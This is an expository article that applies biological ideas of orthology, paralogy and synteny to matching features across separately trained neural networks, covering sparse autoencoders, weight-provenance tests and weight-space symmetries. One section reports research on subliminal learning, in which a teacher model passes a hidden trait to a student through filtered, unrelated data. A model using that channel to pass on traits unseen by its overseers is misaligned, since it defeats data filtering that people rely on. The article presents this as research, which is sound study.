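# Orthology, paralogy and synteny as guides to matching features across independently trained neural networks

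## Orthologs, paralogs, synteny and the problem of matching units

Matching units across neural networks means deciding which part of one trained network, if any, is the same as a given part of another. Suppose a researcher has found a unit in model A that becomes active on text about legal contracts, and has worked out what triggers it and how it affects the output. Much of this work may carry over to model B, which was trained separately, if B contains the same unit. Otherwise the researcher has to start again, which is still better than relying on a wrong match.

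Biologists have faced a version of this matching problem for two centuries, first with bones and later with genes. They use descent to separate genes that diverged when a species split (orthologs) from genes that diverged when a gene was copied (paralogs), and conserved gene neighbourhoods along chromosomes (synteny) help them tell the two apart. No published method appears to apply the distinction between orthologs and paralogs to units in neural networks. Any such use is an inference from biology, and parts of that inference are weak.

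### Neurons, features, autoencoders and seeds

A neural network is a large arithmetic function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set during training. Its smallest repeated part is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce its output, called its activation. Neurons are the obvious thing to match because they are easy to list, but many respond to several unrelated properties of the input, so researchers often work with features instead. The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons form a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space along which activations vary with some property of the input, and it can involve many neurons. Here, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature.

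Nobody hands the researcher a list of features. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a vector of activations $x$ it computes

$$x \approx b + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_m(x)\,d_m$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $m$ is the size of the dictionary, usually much larger than the number of dimensions in $x$. The number $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, and it is zero for nearly all features. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder vector, the direction that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. We can therefore compare features by the inputs on which they are active and by their decoder directions.

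Most current language models are transformers, in which a running vector called the residual stream passes through the whole network. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Researchers often fit SAEs to the residual stream.

Training also involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, and a number called the seed fixes them. Two runs that differ only in their seeds start and end with different weights, and neuron 512 in one need not correspond to neuron 512 in the other. An SAE has its own seed, so two SAEs trained on the same model can have somewhat different dictionaries.

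### Fitch's distinction

The evolutionary biologist Walter Fitch introduced the terms ortholog and paralog in 1970 for two kinds of homology. Fitch (2000) defined two characters, which can be genes, bones or behaviours, as homologous if they descend, usually with divergence, from the same ancestral character. The definition does not depend on similarity, and Fitch rejected defining homology by any fixed threshold of it. Two genes can be 80% identical but not 80% homologous, because they either share an ancestor or do not. Common ancestry is a fact about the past that biologists infer, with varying certainty, from what they can measure now.

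Genes made of pieces from several other genes are an exception. Each piece has its own history, so the gene as a whole is no longer the right thing to trace, and Fitch accepted that one can speak of partial homology in such cases.

In Fitch's 1970 distinction, two homologs are orthologs if a species split separated them and paralogs if a duplication did. In *Orthology*, Fernández, Gabaldón and Dessimoz (2019) reprint the original passage, which shows that Fitch wanted the terms for reconstructing the family tree of species. A tree built from orthologs branches where the species branched, but if paralogs are included, some of the forks will record gene duplications instead. The definition therefore doesn't imply that orthologs have the same function, which biologists have had to test separately.

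Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is the standard example. It contains two kinds of chain, alpha and beta, encoded by separate genes. The gene tree starts with a single globin gene in an ancestor of the jawed vertebrates. A duplication produced two adjacent copies, one of which gave rise to the alpha-globins and the other to the beta-globins. *Distinctive Patterns of Evolution of the δ-Globin Gene (HBD) in Primates* dates this duplication to about 450 to 500 million years ago. When the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split a few million years ago, each population inherited both genes. Leaving out all other species and globin genes, the tree has one old fork, where the gene duplicated, and a recent fork on each of its two branches, where the species split. The four tips are human alpha, chimpanzee alpha, human beta and chimpanzee beta.

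To classify a pair of genes, one traces both back to where their lineages meet. Human beta and chimpanzee beta meet at the species split, so they are orthologs, as Salvetti (2024), in *Orthologous gene*, explains for the beta-globins of different species generally. Human alpha and human beta meet at the duplication, so they are paralogs. Human alpha and chimpanzee beta are also paralogs, even though they are in different species, because their lineages meet at the same duplication. Fernández and colleagues make the same point with mouse alpha and human beta. Such pairs cause confusion because people often use "ortholog" loosely for any related gene in another species. Of the six pairs in this small tree, two are orthologous and four are paralogous.

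### Copies made before and after the split

How a duplication affects matching depends on when it happened. Biologists take a species split as the reference and call paralogs that arose before it out-paralogs and those that arose after it in-paralogs. Relative to the human–chimpanzee split, alpha- and beta-globin are out-paralogs, because the duplication happened long before the two species existed. Both species inherited both genes, so each gene has one correct match in the other species.

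In-paralogs break that pairing. *Reconstructing Evolutionary Histories with Hierarchical Orthologous Groups* (Sarton-Lohéac, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a gene that was single in the common ancestor of humans and dogs and later duplicated only on the human side. Each human copy diverged from the dog gene at the species split, so both are orthologs of the dog gene, and it is a mistake to ask which is the real one. Such copies are usually called co-orthologs.

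Fernández and colleagues use the insulin genes to show that orthology is not transitive. Humans have one insulin gene, *INS*, while mice have two, *Ins1* and *Ins2*, because the gene duplicated within the rodent lineage. *Ins1* and *Ins2* are each orthologous to *INS*, but they are paralogs of each other. Anyone who groups genes by linking matched pairs will therefore eventually put paralogs in the same group.

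The labels also depend on the chosen split. Walt, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Globin Superfamily of Sharks, Skates, and Rays*, place a single progenitor of the alpha and beta families in the last common ancestor of all vertebrates. Alpha and beta are therefore in-paralogs relative to the older split between jawed and jawless vertebrates. Gabaldón and Koonin (2013), in *Functional and evolutionary implications of gene orthology*, give a similar example from the transferrins, a family of iron-transport proteins. Two human transferrin genes are out-paralogs relative to the vertebrate ancestor but in-paralogs relative to the older chordate ancestor.

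### Similarity without ancestry

Two things can also resemble each other with no common source. The anatomist Richard Owen distinguished analogues from homologues in 1843, before Darwin had published on evolution. According to Brigandt, in *Homology*, Owen defined an analogue as a part with the same function in a different animal, and a homologue as the same organ whatever its form and function. Modern biologists have added ancestry to these definitions. Fitch defined analogy as the relationship between similar characters that descended convergently from unrelated ancestors.

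Whether two features count as analogous depends on what one is comparing. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs, which both groups inherited from the same flightless reptile, but analogous as structures for flight, which evolved separately in each line. Similarly, the enzyme lysozyme adapted independently to a fermenting foregut in leaf-eating colobine monkeys and in hoofed animals such as cattle. Five of the nine amino-acid changes on the monkey branch also occurred on the hoofed-animal branch. Fitch still classed the genes as orthologs, and only their foregut function as analogous.

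Function converges fairly often. Gabaldón and Koonin cite a survey which found that, for up to 10% of enzymatic reactions, different organisms use unrelated enzymes. But Fitch knew of no proven case of convergence in whole gene sequences. A long sequence can vary in so many ways that strong overall similarity almost always means common descent. Biologists can test this by reconstructing the probable ancestral sequence of each family and comparing the two ancestors. If the ancestors were more alike than their modern descendants, the families have been diverging from a common source, and if they were less alike, the families have been converging. By this test, alpha- and beta-globin are homologs.

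### Gene order as evidence of origin

Similarity is much less useful for telling one homolog from another. *Positional Homology in Bacterial Genomes* points out that the original and the copy are identical immediately after a duplication. Comparing their sequences therefore can't show which is which, but their surroundings may differ.

Synteny first meant only that two genes lay on the same chromosome. Most genome researchers now use it to mean that a grouping or order of genes recurs on the chromosomes of different species. *The promise and pitfalls of synteny in phylogenomics* (Steenwyk and King, 2024) distinguishes microsynteny, where a few genes keep their order, from macrosynteny, where blocks of hundreds or thousands of genes stay together.

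Gene order can show origin because offspring inherit chromosomes in long stretches, so a gene normally arrives with its neighbours. The order changes only when a piece of chromosome breaks off, flips, moves or fuses with another, and most neighbourhoods survive over moderate spans of time. Even a few genes can be arranged in many orders, so two lineages are unlikely to arrive at the same one by chance. The neighbours need not work together for this to hold. Rearrangements are different events from the small mutations that alter a gene's sequence, so Steenwyk and King treat them as an independent source of information, useful where sequences are inconclusive.

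Neighbouring genes can have unrelated functions. In birds and mammals, the beta-globin genes, which help carry oxygen, sit in the middle of an array of olfactory genes, which serve the sense of smell. Patel, Cooper and colleagues (2008), in *Platypus globin genes and flanking loci suggest a new insertional model*, used this location to work out how the beta-globin clusters of birds and mammals are related. An earlier hypothesis held that the whole alpha–beta region had been duplicated onto a second chromosome, and that birds then kept one beta copy and mammals the other, which would make the two clusters paralogs. Because both clusters lie among olfactory genes, Patel and colleagues concluded instead that a single beta-globin gene was inserted into that array more than 315 million years ago, before birds and mammals diverged, and that the clusters are orthologs.

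Neighbours can also distinguish an original from its copy, because a segment duplicated to a new site usually leaves its old surroundings behind. Gao and Miller (2020), in *Primary orthologs from local sequence context*, align a segment in one genome with each of its two candidates in the other and extend the match outwards. The match continues into the flanking DNA for the original, but normally stops at the edge of the duplicated piece for the copy. The copy is still an ortholog, since Fitch's definition does not depend on location, so biologists use a separate term, positional ortholog, for the one that stayed in place.

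Genomic context matters most when genes have been lost. Early vertebrates had two copies of a gene called globin-X. Walt and colleagues found that sharks, skates and rays kept only the first, and that their relatives the chimaeras, such as the elephant fish, kept only the second. The two surviving genes are paralogs, but anyone comparing only these fishes would naturally pair them as orthologs because each group has just one. This situation is called hidden paralogy. The spotted gar, a bony fish, still has both copies. The genes neighbouring one copy match those in sharks and rays, and the genes neighbouring the other match those in the elephant fish.

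Shared neighbourhoods are still fallible evidence of common descent. Walt and colleagues report that myoglobin in cartilaginous fishes has lost the neighbours it has in other jawed vertebrates, so a missing neighbourhood does not rule out common descent. Unrelated lineages sometimes undergo the same rearrangement, and Steenwyk and King note that gene order and DNA sequence give different family trees for closely related walnut species. Function can also keep genes together. *SYNPHONI* attributes some microsynteny in animals to genes that must stay near the DNA that regulates them, though it describes the functional significance of synteny overall as elusive. *OMA orthology in 2024* treats conserved neighbourhoods as possible signs that adjacent genes work together, an approach that has led to the discovery of new metabolic pathways and bacterial defence systems. Where selection has kept genes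 side by side, their closeness is weaker evidence of ancestry than the closeness of beta-globin to the olfactory genes.

### Ancestor, duplication, neighbourhood

For models A and B, these ideas raise three questions: is there an ancestor, is there a duplication, and is there a neighbourhood?

The terms ortholog and paralog apply only where there is a common ancestor. Two models that began as copies of the same trained network and then received different further training have one, and its weights may still be available, whereas biologists cannot examine the first globin gene directly. Two models trained from scratch with different seeds have no earlier network in common. If a unit in model B passes a stated test of sameness with a unit in model A, it is a convergent counterpart, because the two units arose separately. Their relationship is closer to that between flight in birds and bats than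 to that between a pair of beta-globins, however similar the units are. Biologists can infer common descent from similar sequences because long sequences so rarely converge, but two networks that learn the same task from the same data have an obvious reason to develop similar units independently.

Duplication is harder to identify. Ordinary training adjusts a network's existing weights. It does not copy a neuron and let the copies diverge, although engineers can do this deliberately when they enlarge a network. A researcher may still find that one feature in A matches two in B, as *INS* matches *Ins1* and *Ins2*, but the resemblance is only in the number of features. B's SAE may simply have had a larger dictionary and divided the same property more finely, without any duplication.

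The neurons in a layer have no meaningful order; swapping two of them, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A unit's closest equivalent to a gene's neighbourhood is its wiring, meaning the units that feed it and the units it feeds. Anatomists used similar evidence long before genome sequencing. Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire's principle of connections, as Brigandt describes it, identified a part by its position relative to other parts and its connections with them, and muscles by the nerves that supply them. But wiring has a drawback as evidence of origin, because it is tied to function. The olfactory genes are informative about beta-globin because they do nothing for it, whereas a neuron's incoming weights determine what it responds to and its outgoing weights determine what it affects. Two units may therefore have similar wiring simply because they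 do the same job.

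## Establishing whether the two models share an ancestor

Before calling units in models A and B orthologs or paralogs, we have to know whether the two models share an ancestor. Many released models do, occasionally contrary to their documentation, and a researcher with access to the weights can usually tell.

### The argument from descent

Each training step only adjusts weights that already exist, so we can trace a neuron in trained model A back, step by step, to its random initialization, where its history ends. We can do the same for a neuron in model B. If the two models began with separate random draws, these histories end at different neurons, and the two neurons have no common ancestor.

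Whether two genes are orthologs or paralogs depends on the event that separated their lineages from a common ancestor. Independently trained networks have no common ancestor, so neither term applies, and matching units are convergent counterparts however similar they are. Biologists have to infer ancestry from similarity, but the starting point of a training run is usually recorded.

The argument is a little different for features, because a feature for legal contracts, for example, generally has no recognisable forerunner in a network of random weights. It forms during training, so two separately started models each form their own.

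Researchers who trace the provenance of language models also define shared ancestry by initial weights rather than training data. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, count two models as independent if their random initial weights were independent, even if both learned from the same data. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, use the biological term and call two models homologous if and only if they start from the same random weights, regardless of how much training data they share.

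Distilled models are hard to classify. In distillation, developers train model B on the outputs of model A, so B's units may resemble A's partly because of what A's units do, and it is a stretch to say they arose separately. Still, the influence passes through A's outputs, and no unit of A becomes a unit of B. Zhu and colleagues therefore class a distilled model as independent of its teacher, provided it had its own random start.

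### Data and architecture as a common cause

Models A and B may have the same architecture, training text and objective, and one could call this shared background their ancestor.

The models' shared training text, architecture and objective explain why they are alike, but a common cause is not necessarily a common ancestor. Two units share descent only if both developed from the same earlier unit through a series of changes. The training text contains contracts but no contract-detecting unit, and the architecture sets the number of neurons in each layer but not their weights. The nearest biological equivalent to a shared objective is a shared selective pressure, which Brigandt says biologists use to explain convergence.

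A better reply starts from biologists who do not base homology on ancestry alone. Brigandt describes developmental approaches, sometimes called the biological homology concept, in which biologists try to explain why the same body part reappears in each generation and keeps its identity while its details change. *On the hodological criterion for homology* (2015) goes further and proposes that a brain structure gets its identity from its relations with the rest of the nervous system (hodology is the study of neural connections). On this view, the definition of homology does not depend on whether both species inherited the structure or evolved it in parallel, though that history still matters for explaining the homology.

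The article's test case is the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large region in the forebrain of birds and reptiles. Some anatomists match it to the mammalian neocortex, others to the amygdala and its neighbours, and much of the dispute has depended on which genes are active in the embryo. The article recommends tracing the region's circuits instead.

This account suits neural networks well. Two models with the same architecture, data and objective go through the same kind of development. If a certain unit keeps appearing in independently trained models, with the same inputs and effects, one could reasonably call it the same unit each time because a repeatable process regularly produces it. However, this does not justify calling the units orthologs, because orthology depends on whether the copies diverged through a split or a duplication, and this account sets ancestry aside.

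Shared development is also a poor guide to homology in biology. The gene *pax-6* helps build both the compound eyes of insects and the camera eyes of vertebrates, although, as Brigandt notes, these did not evolve from a common ancestral eye. Conversely, the gut is homologous across vertebrates, yet it forms from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity in sharks and from the floor in lampreys. Biologists use the term deep homology where very different structures depend on the same inherited genetic machinery. That may be the closest biological parallel to two models with a common architecture. The design has a lineage because engineers copied it from one project to the next, but the units that form within it do not inherit that lineage. Brigandt notes more generally that homology at one level of organisation does not establish whether there is homology at another.

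### Agnology

In *Computational strategies for cross-species knowledge transfer and translational biomedicine*, Mancuso, Johnson and colleagues (2024) use the recently coined word "agnologs" for genes that are functionally equivalent in different species, whatever their evolutionary origin. The word also covers sets of genes and whole biological systems.

Medical researchers want to apply findings from mice or zebrafish to humans, but orthology is an imperfect guide because orthologs can change function. Proteins that do the same job in two species are also not always the most similar in sequence. Newer methods therefore match genes by other criteria, such as whether they interact with similar sets of partners, and the matches may include both orthologs and unrelated genes.

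Mancuso and colleagues wanted a term for matching genes that is noncommittal about origin, because the origin of a gene match is often unclear. Their term, "agnolog", also fits matching features in neural networks. When two models were started separately, though, the origin of a match is clear enough to use the more specific term "convergent counterpart".

### Earlier comparisons with evolution

Chris Olah and others repeatedly found the same features and circuits in separately trained vision models, which they called universality. In a blog note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah likens this to convergent evolution, such as dolphins and bats evolving echolocation separately.

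Olah added that the famous cases of convergence concern abilities, such as flight, but a feature is an internal part. A feature recurring in two networks is more like two organisms independently adopting the same chemical. When a whole circuit recurs, down to the pattern of connections, the best comparison may be the same mutation arising more than once.

Olah's note also discusses how several specialised features often replace one general feature in larger models. Many vision models have high-low frequency detectors, which detect a boundary between coarse and fine texture. One of the largest models Olah had studied had separate detectors for high-to-medium and medium-to-low boundaries. Olah suggested genome duplication as a possible parallel, since a spare copy of a gene is free to evolve in a new direction, but found the comparison weak because gene copies come from a duplication event,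 whereas the specialised features emerge from training. Another problem, not raised in the note, is that the large model usually isn't a descendant of the small one, so its specialised features did not develop from the small model's general feature.

*Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article in F1000Research, applies evolutionary vocabulary to whole architectures. It treats ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two image-recognition networks that share a design but differ in number of layers, as homologues. Its example of convergence is convolutional networks and vision transformers, which handle the same images with very different designs. The article proposes a family tree of architectures and describes an existing method that compares two of them by aligning their layer sequences with an algorithm biologists devised for proteins and DNA.

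The article calls its analogies "conceptual rather than literal", and they concern network architecture. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained from different seeds would be identical if compared by architecture, although no unit in one shares an ancestor with any unit in the other. The article also describes a tiny network that computes AND, OR or XOR depending only on its weights, which shows how little the architecture determines what a network computes.

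### Models that do share an ancestor

Models often descend from other models because training from scratch is expensive. Developers reuse weights in several ways, and each affects the units differently.

| Route | What the developer does | Example | What the models inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same initial weights | Starts two runs from one random draw and varies the data or its order | Pythia-160M and its "data-seed" variants | Neurons, though not the features they later acquire |
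| Fork from a checkpoint | Saves a partly or fully trained model and continues it in two directions | Two separate fine-tunes of Llama 2 | Neurons and any features present at the fork |
| Fine-tuning or continued pretraining | Trains an existing model further | Llama 2 and Llemma | The same, but one model is the other's ancestor |
| Pruning | Removes layers or neurons, then usually trains what remains | Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B | The units that survive |
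| Enlargement | Builds a bigger model from the weights of a smaller one | Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | The smaller model's units, sometimes in several copies |

Of these, only enlargement can copy a unit within a model, so only it is likely to produce anything like a paralog. The others mostly produce pairs of units separated by a split between models, which are the network equivalent of orthologs.

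If two models share only their random initial weights, neuron 512 in one is homologous to neuron 512 in the other, because they began as the same neuron. But if both later come to respond to legal contracts, they acquired that response after the split. Like Fitch's bird and bat wings, they are homologous in structure but only analogous in function. If the models were instead forked from a trained checkpoint, they may have inherited the response, and the researcher can check whether the checkpoint already had it.

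A model can also combine parts with different origins. Zhu and colleagues developed a version of their test that works on individual parts, and found that StripedHyena-7B shares layers with Mistral-7B, which has a different architecture. Fitch allowed the phrase "partial homology" for this situation, in which one has to ask about ancestry layer by layer.

### Detecting descent from the weights

Documentation is not always reliable. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) needed versions of the small language model Pythia-160M that had different initial weights but saw the data in the same order. A public collection called PolyPythia offered three. Their weights differed from Pythia-160M's at step 0, before any training, but were identical by step 1, apparently because something had reset them.

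Tang and colleagues confirmed that the final models descended from the copied weights by checking spare rows in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). These rows are for tokens that never occur, so no data affects them, and they only shrink slowly under a routine penalty on large weights. In the final models, they still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1. The other weights had drifted about as far from Pythia-160M's as those of models trained on reordered data.

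A more general method is Zhang and Goldstein's Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction (MDIR), which needs only the weights and does not run either model. Let $E$ and $E'$ be the embedding matrices of the two models, restricted to the tokens they have in common, and let $d$ be the length of each token's vector. MDIR begins by computing

$$A = E^{\mathsf T}E', \qquad U = A\,(A^{\mathsf T}A)^{-1/2}$$

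The matrix $U$ is the rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, that best maps one model's token vectors onto the other's. MDIR then searches for the permutation $P$ closest to $U$, where a permutation is a one-to-one pairing of the $d$ coordinates in one model with the $d$ coordinates in the other. It measures closeness by the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(PU^{\mathsf T})$, which is the sum of the $d$ entries of $U$ that the pairing selects. If the two sets of vectors differ only in the order of their coordinates, the trace equals $d$.

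To judge whether a given trace could be an accident, Zhang and Goldstein work out what would happen if $U$ were a completely random rotation. For one pairing chosen in advance, the trace would be close to zero, and the chance of its reaching a large value $c$ would fall roughly as $\exp(-c^2/2)$. But MDIR picks the best of all $d!$ possible pairings, so the estimate has to be multiplied by that number:

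$$p = d!\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(PU^{\mathsf T})^2\right)$$

For $d = 512$, the number of pairings, $512!$, is about $e^{2686}$, so the trace has to exceed $\sqrt{2 \times 2686}$, or about 73, before the bound drops below 1. This is a seventh of the maximum trace. Above this point the bound falls very quickly, because the trace is squared. Zhang and Goldstein give $0.4d$ as a typical trace for related models. Here that would be about 205, making $p$ around $10^{-7900}$.

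#### Why the coordinates survive training

The method works because training does not tend to rotate a model. If we rotate the residual stream of a transformer and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the outputs stay the same, and so does the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and that direction contains no rotation because rotation does not change the loss. In the ideal case, a model therefore keeps its initial orientation, and two descendants of the same initial weights have almost no rotation between them. Two separately started models may both place "cat" near "dog", but each arrangement as a whole has its own random orientation.

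Adam and its variant AdamW, the optimisers behind most large language models, do not quite fit this argument. They scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the result depends on the choice of coordinates. Zhang and Goldstein have no proof for this case, but they expect Adam to follow the gradient closely enough. They report that the signal stays very strong even after AdamW training on trillions more tokens.

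The test of Zhu and colleagues avoids the difficulty by using permutations of neurons instead of rotations. Shuffling a layer's neurons before training with Adam produces the same trained network with its neurons shuffled in the same way. If models A and B are independent, every shuffled version of A was therefore as likely as the real one. The test compares B with A and with many shuffled copies of A. If the real A is more similar to B than nearly all the copies are, the two models are related. This gives exact p-values. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, including pairs with Llemma, which had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2. A developer could defeat it by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues also offer a version that aligns the neurons first, but its p-values are not exact.

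#### Results and blind spots

LeaFBench is a benchmark for deciding which language models derive from which. MDIR classified every pair correctly, while four earlier methods were between 81.2% and 99.6% accurate. Any threshold for $p$ between 0.001 and $10^{-125,105}$ gave the same classifications. The benchmark has no pruned or enlarged models, so Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 other models. MDIR found all the known relationships and identified the layers that Meta's developers used to build a pruned Llama model. None of the LeaFBench models had been disguised in the more elaborate ways that Zhang and Goldstein describe, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well MDIR would handle such disguises.

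Another experiment bears on whether shared training data can substitute for a shared ancestor. Zhang and Goldstein trained four language models of 291 million parameters, using two seeds and two datasets, one of general web text and one of mathematical pages. Models with the same seed had clearly aligned embeddings, even when they were trained on different datasets. There was no significant alignment between models with different seeds, even when they were trained on the same data. Some block-like patterns did appear in the attention matrices of these models, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so shared data produced a looser resemblance.

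MDIR can miss a real descendant. Zhang and Goldstein took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its embeddings with zeros and trained it further with a different set of tokens. After 1.64 billion tokens, the trace was 94.5, which is not significant for vectors of length 896. After 3.28 billion, it was 179.6, with $p$ near $10^{-4750}$, and 828 of the 896 coordinates were correctly paired. By 4.82 billion, all of them were. The new embeddings started at zero, so they can only have picked up the old coordinates from the inherited layers above them. So although a significant result is very strong evidence of common descent, a non-significant result is weaker evidence of independence.

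MDIR also cannot yet reconstruct a family tree, so it cannot show which two of three related models are closest or what their last common ancestor was like. Telling orthologs from paralogs requires knowing the order of splits and duplications, and for now that information has to come from the developers.

Evidence of shared ancestry is much weaker without access to the weights. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell models apart by their text even when the models had trained on identical data and differed only in details such as the seed. However, telling two models apart does not show whether they are related. Similar answers may not show this either, since Zhang and Goldstein cite work in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

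### Subliminal learning

Shared initial weights can leave a statistical trace, and experiments suggest that they can also affect how models behave, so they may matter to people matching units as well as to auditors. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the trait, they trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student developed the same preference. According to Scientific American, this worked only if the two networks were very similar, for example separate fine-tunes of the same base model.

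Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about it, which *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Suppose a teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher then learns something. If the student takes one small training step towards any of the teacher's outputs, its weights move in a direction that agrees with the teacher's change or, at worst, is at right angles to it. The result depends on a given change to the weights having the same effect in both models, not on the subject of the outputs.

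*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the activations. Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote the training data eliminated nearly all the transfer. Adding it to a model without the trait was enough to produce data that passed the trait on. The student learned a closely aligned direction, as one would expect if the two models use the same coordinates.

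The effect extends to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A copy of the original model was trained on those answers and became better at counting letters. When the student was a Nemotron model, which has a different base, its accuracy reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Tang and colleagues have since shown that a student can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its initial weights. They trained many Pythia students on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal, and counted how often a student came to prefer that animal more than every control student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, 47% when they shared initial weights but had seen the data in a different order, and 19% when both the initial weights and the order differed.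 The typical effect in these successful runs fell even more steeply, from 35 percentage points to 6 and then to 0.8.

Common descent made transfer much stronger in Pythia, but the evidence from other settings is mixed. In OLMo, another family of language models, pairs with the same initial weights but different training text succeeded in 37% of runs, the same rate as pairs that shared neither. Same-model pairs also had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of sampled numbers. Some of the signal may not depend on shared weights. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences that kept only how often each number occurred, and in Pythia these preserved between 40% and 92% of the same-model effect.

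Brockers and colleagues suggest that the shared starting weights of the output layers matter most. They worked with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with one set of outputs for naming the digit and another set with no assigned meaning. The student trained only on the teacher's meaningless outputs for random noise, yet learned to recognise digits. The transfer still worked, though less efficiently, if the student's hidden layers had different starting weights or even a different architecture. It failed completely if the student's digit outputs had different starting weights. The shared output layers gave both networks a common set of coordinates, which the student's hidden layers learned to fit.

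A successful transfer does not prove that two models share an ancestor, since transfer can also succeed between unrelated models. Two models may also have inherited only their output layers. The unit at the same position in the other model is a sensible first guess for a match only where the weights show common descent.

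## Removing differences that come only from the choice of coordinates

When two models have no common ancestor, neuron 512 in one has no particular relation to neuron 512 in the other. Weights are also a poor guide to which neurons match, because two networks can compute exactly the same function even if none of their weights are equal.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show this. Let $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ be the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common nonlinear function that returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, and compare

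$$f(x_1,x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2) + 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)$$

$$g(x_1,x_2) = 1\,\mathrm{relu}(3x_1+3x_2) + 4\,\mathrm{relu}(0.5x_1-0.5x_2)$$

The first neuron in $f$ has incoming weights 1 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 2. The first neuron in $g$ has 3, 3 and 1, and the second neurons also differ in all three weights. But $\mathrm{relu}(3z) = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$, so the first neuron in $g$ contributes $3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)$, the same as the second neuron in $f$. The second neuron in $g$ contributes $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ times $\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$, the same as the first neuron in $f$. The two functions are therefore equal on every input. Averaging the two networks weight by weight gives a different function, because on the input $(0,-1)$ both networks return 2 and the averaged network returns 0.

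A weight-space symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. Transformers have several, which differ between parts of the network.

### The order and scale of neurons

Because the order of neurons is arbitrary, a hidden layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ equivalent orderings, which for 2,048 neurons is about $10^{5894}$.

ReLU neurons also have no fixed scale. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, as in the example. The number has to be positive because $\mathrm{relu}(-z)$ is not $-\mathrm{relu}(z)$. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes several nonlinear functions allow. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, allows only reordering. With no nonlinear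 function, any invertible mixing of the neurons is allowed, because the next layer can undo it.

Scale is easy to remove. In *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, Kutomanov (2026) first rescales each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and compensates in the next layer. For $f$, this gives one neuron with incoming weights $(0.71, -0.71)$ and outgoing weight 2.83, and another with $(0.71, 0.71)$ and 4.24. For $g$, it gives the same two neurons in the opposite order. The only remaining difference is the order, which is harder to resolve in a large layer.

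ReLU also allows the number of neurons to change. Since $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \mathrm{relu}(0.3z) + \mathrm{relu}(0.7z)$, we can replace one neuron with two that are active on the same inputs. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) include this in their catalogue of symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, and note that GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, allows only reordering.

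### Attention heads

The attention part of a transformer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head uses a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$ to score how relevant each token is to each other token, then uses a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$ to copy information from the relevant tokens into the residual stream. The heads' outputs are summed into the stream, so the order of the heads is arbitrary, like the order of neurons.

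The coordinates inside a head are arbitrary as well. The scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}$. If we replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q U$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (U^{-1})^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ is any invertible matrix, then $U$ and its inverse cancel:

$$W_Q U\,U^{-1} W_K^{\mathsf T} = W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}$$

The same trick works for the value and output matrices. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that plain attention has no other symmetries, except for weights that almost never occur.

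Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key coordinates in pairs by an angle that depends on how far apart two tokens are. That rotation sits between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so most choices of $U$ no longer cancel. Tran and colleagues prove that $U$ cancels only if it rotates and uniformly stretches each pair of coordinates separately. In a head with 64 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters in $U$ from 4,096 to 64. Each pair also has its own rate of rotation, which can be used to match pairs in model A to pairs in model B, at least as far as position is concerned. Rotary encoding doesn't restrict the choice of coordinates for the value and output matrices.

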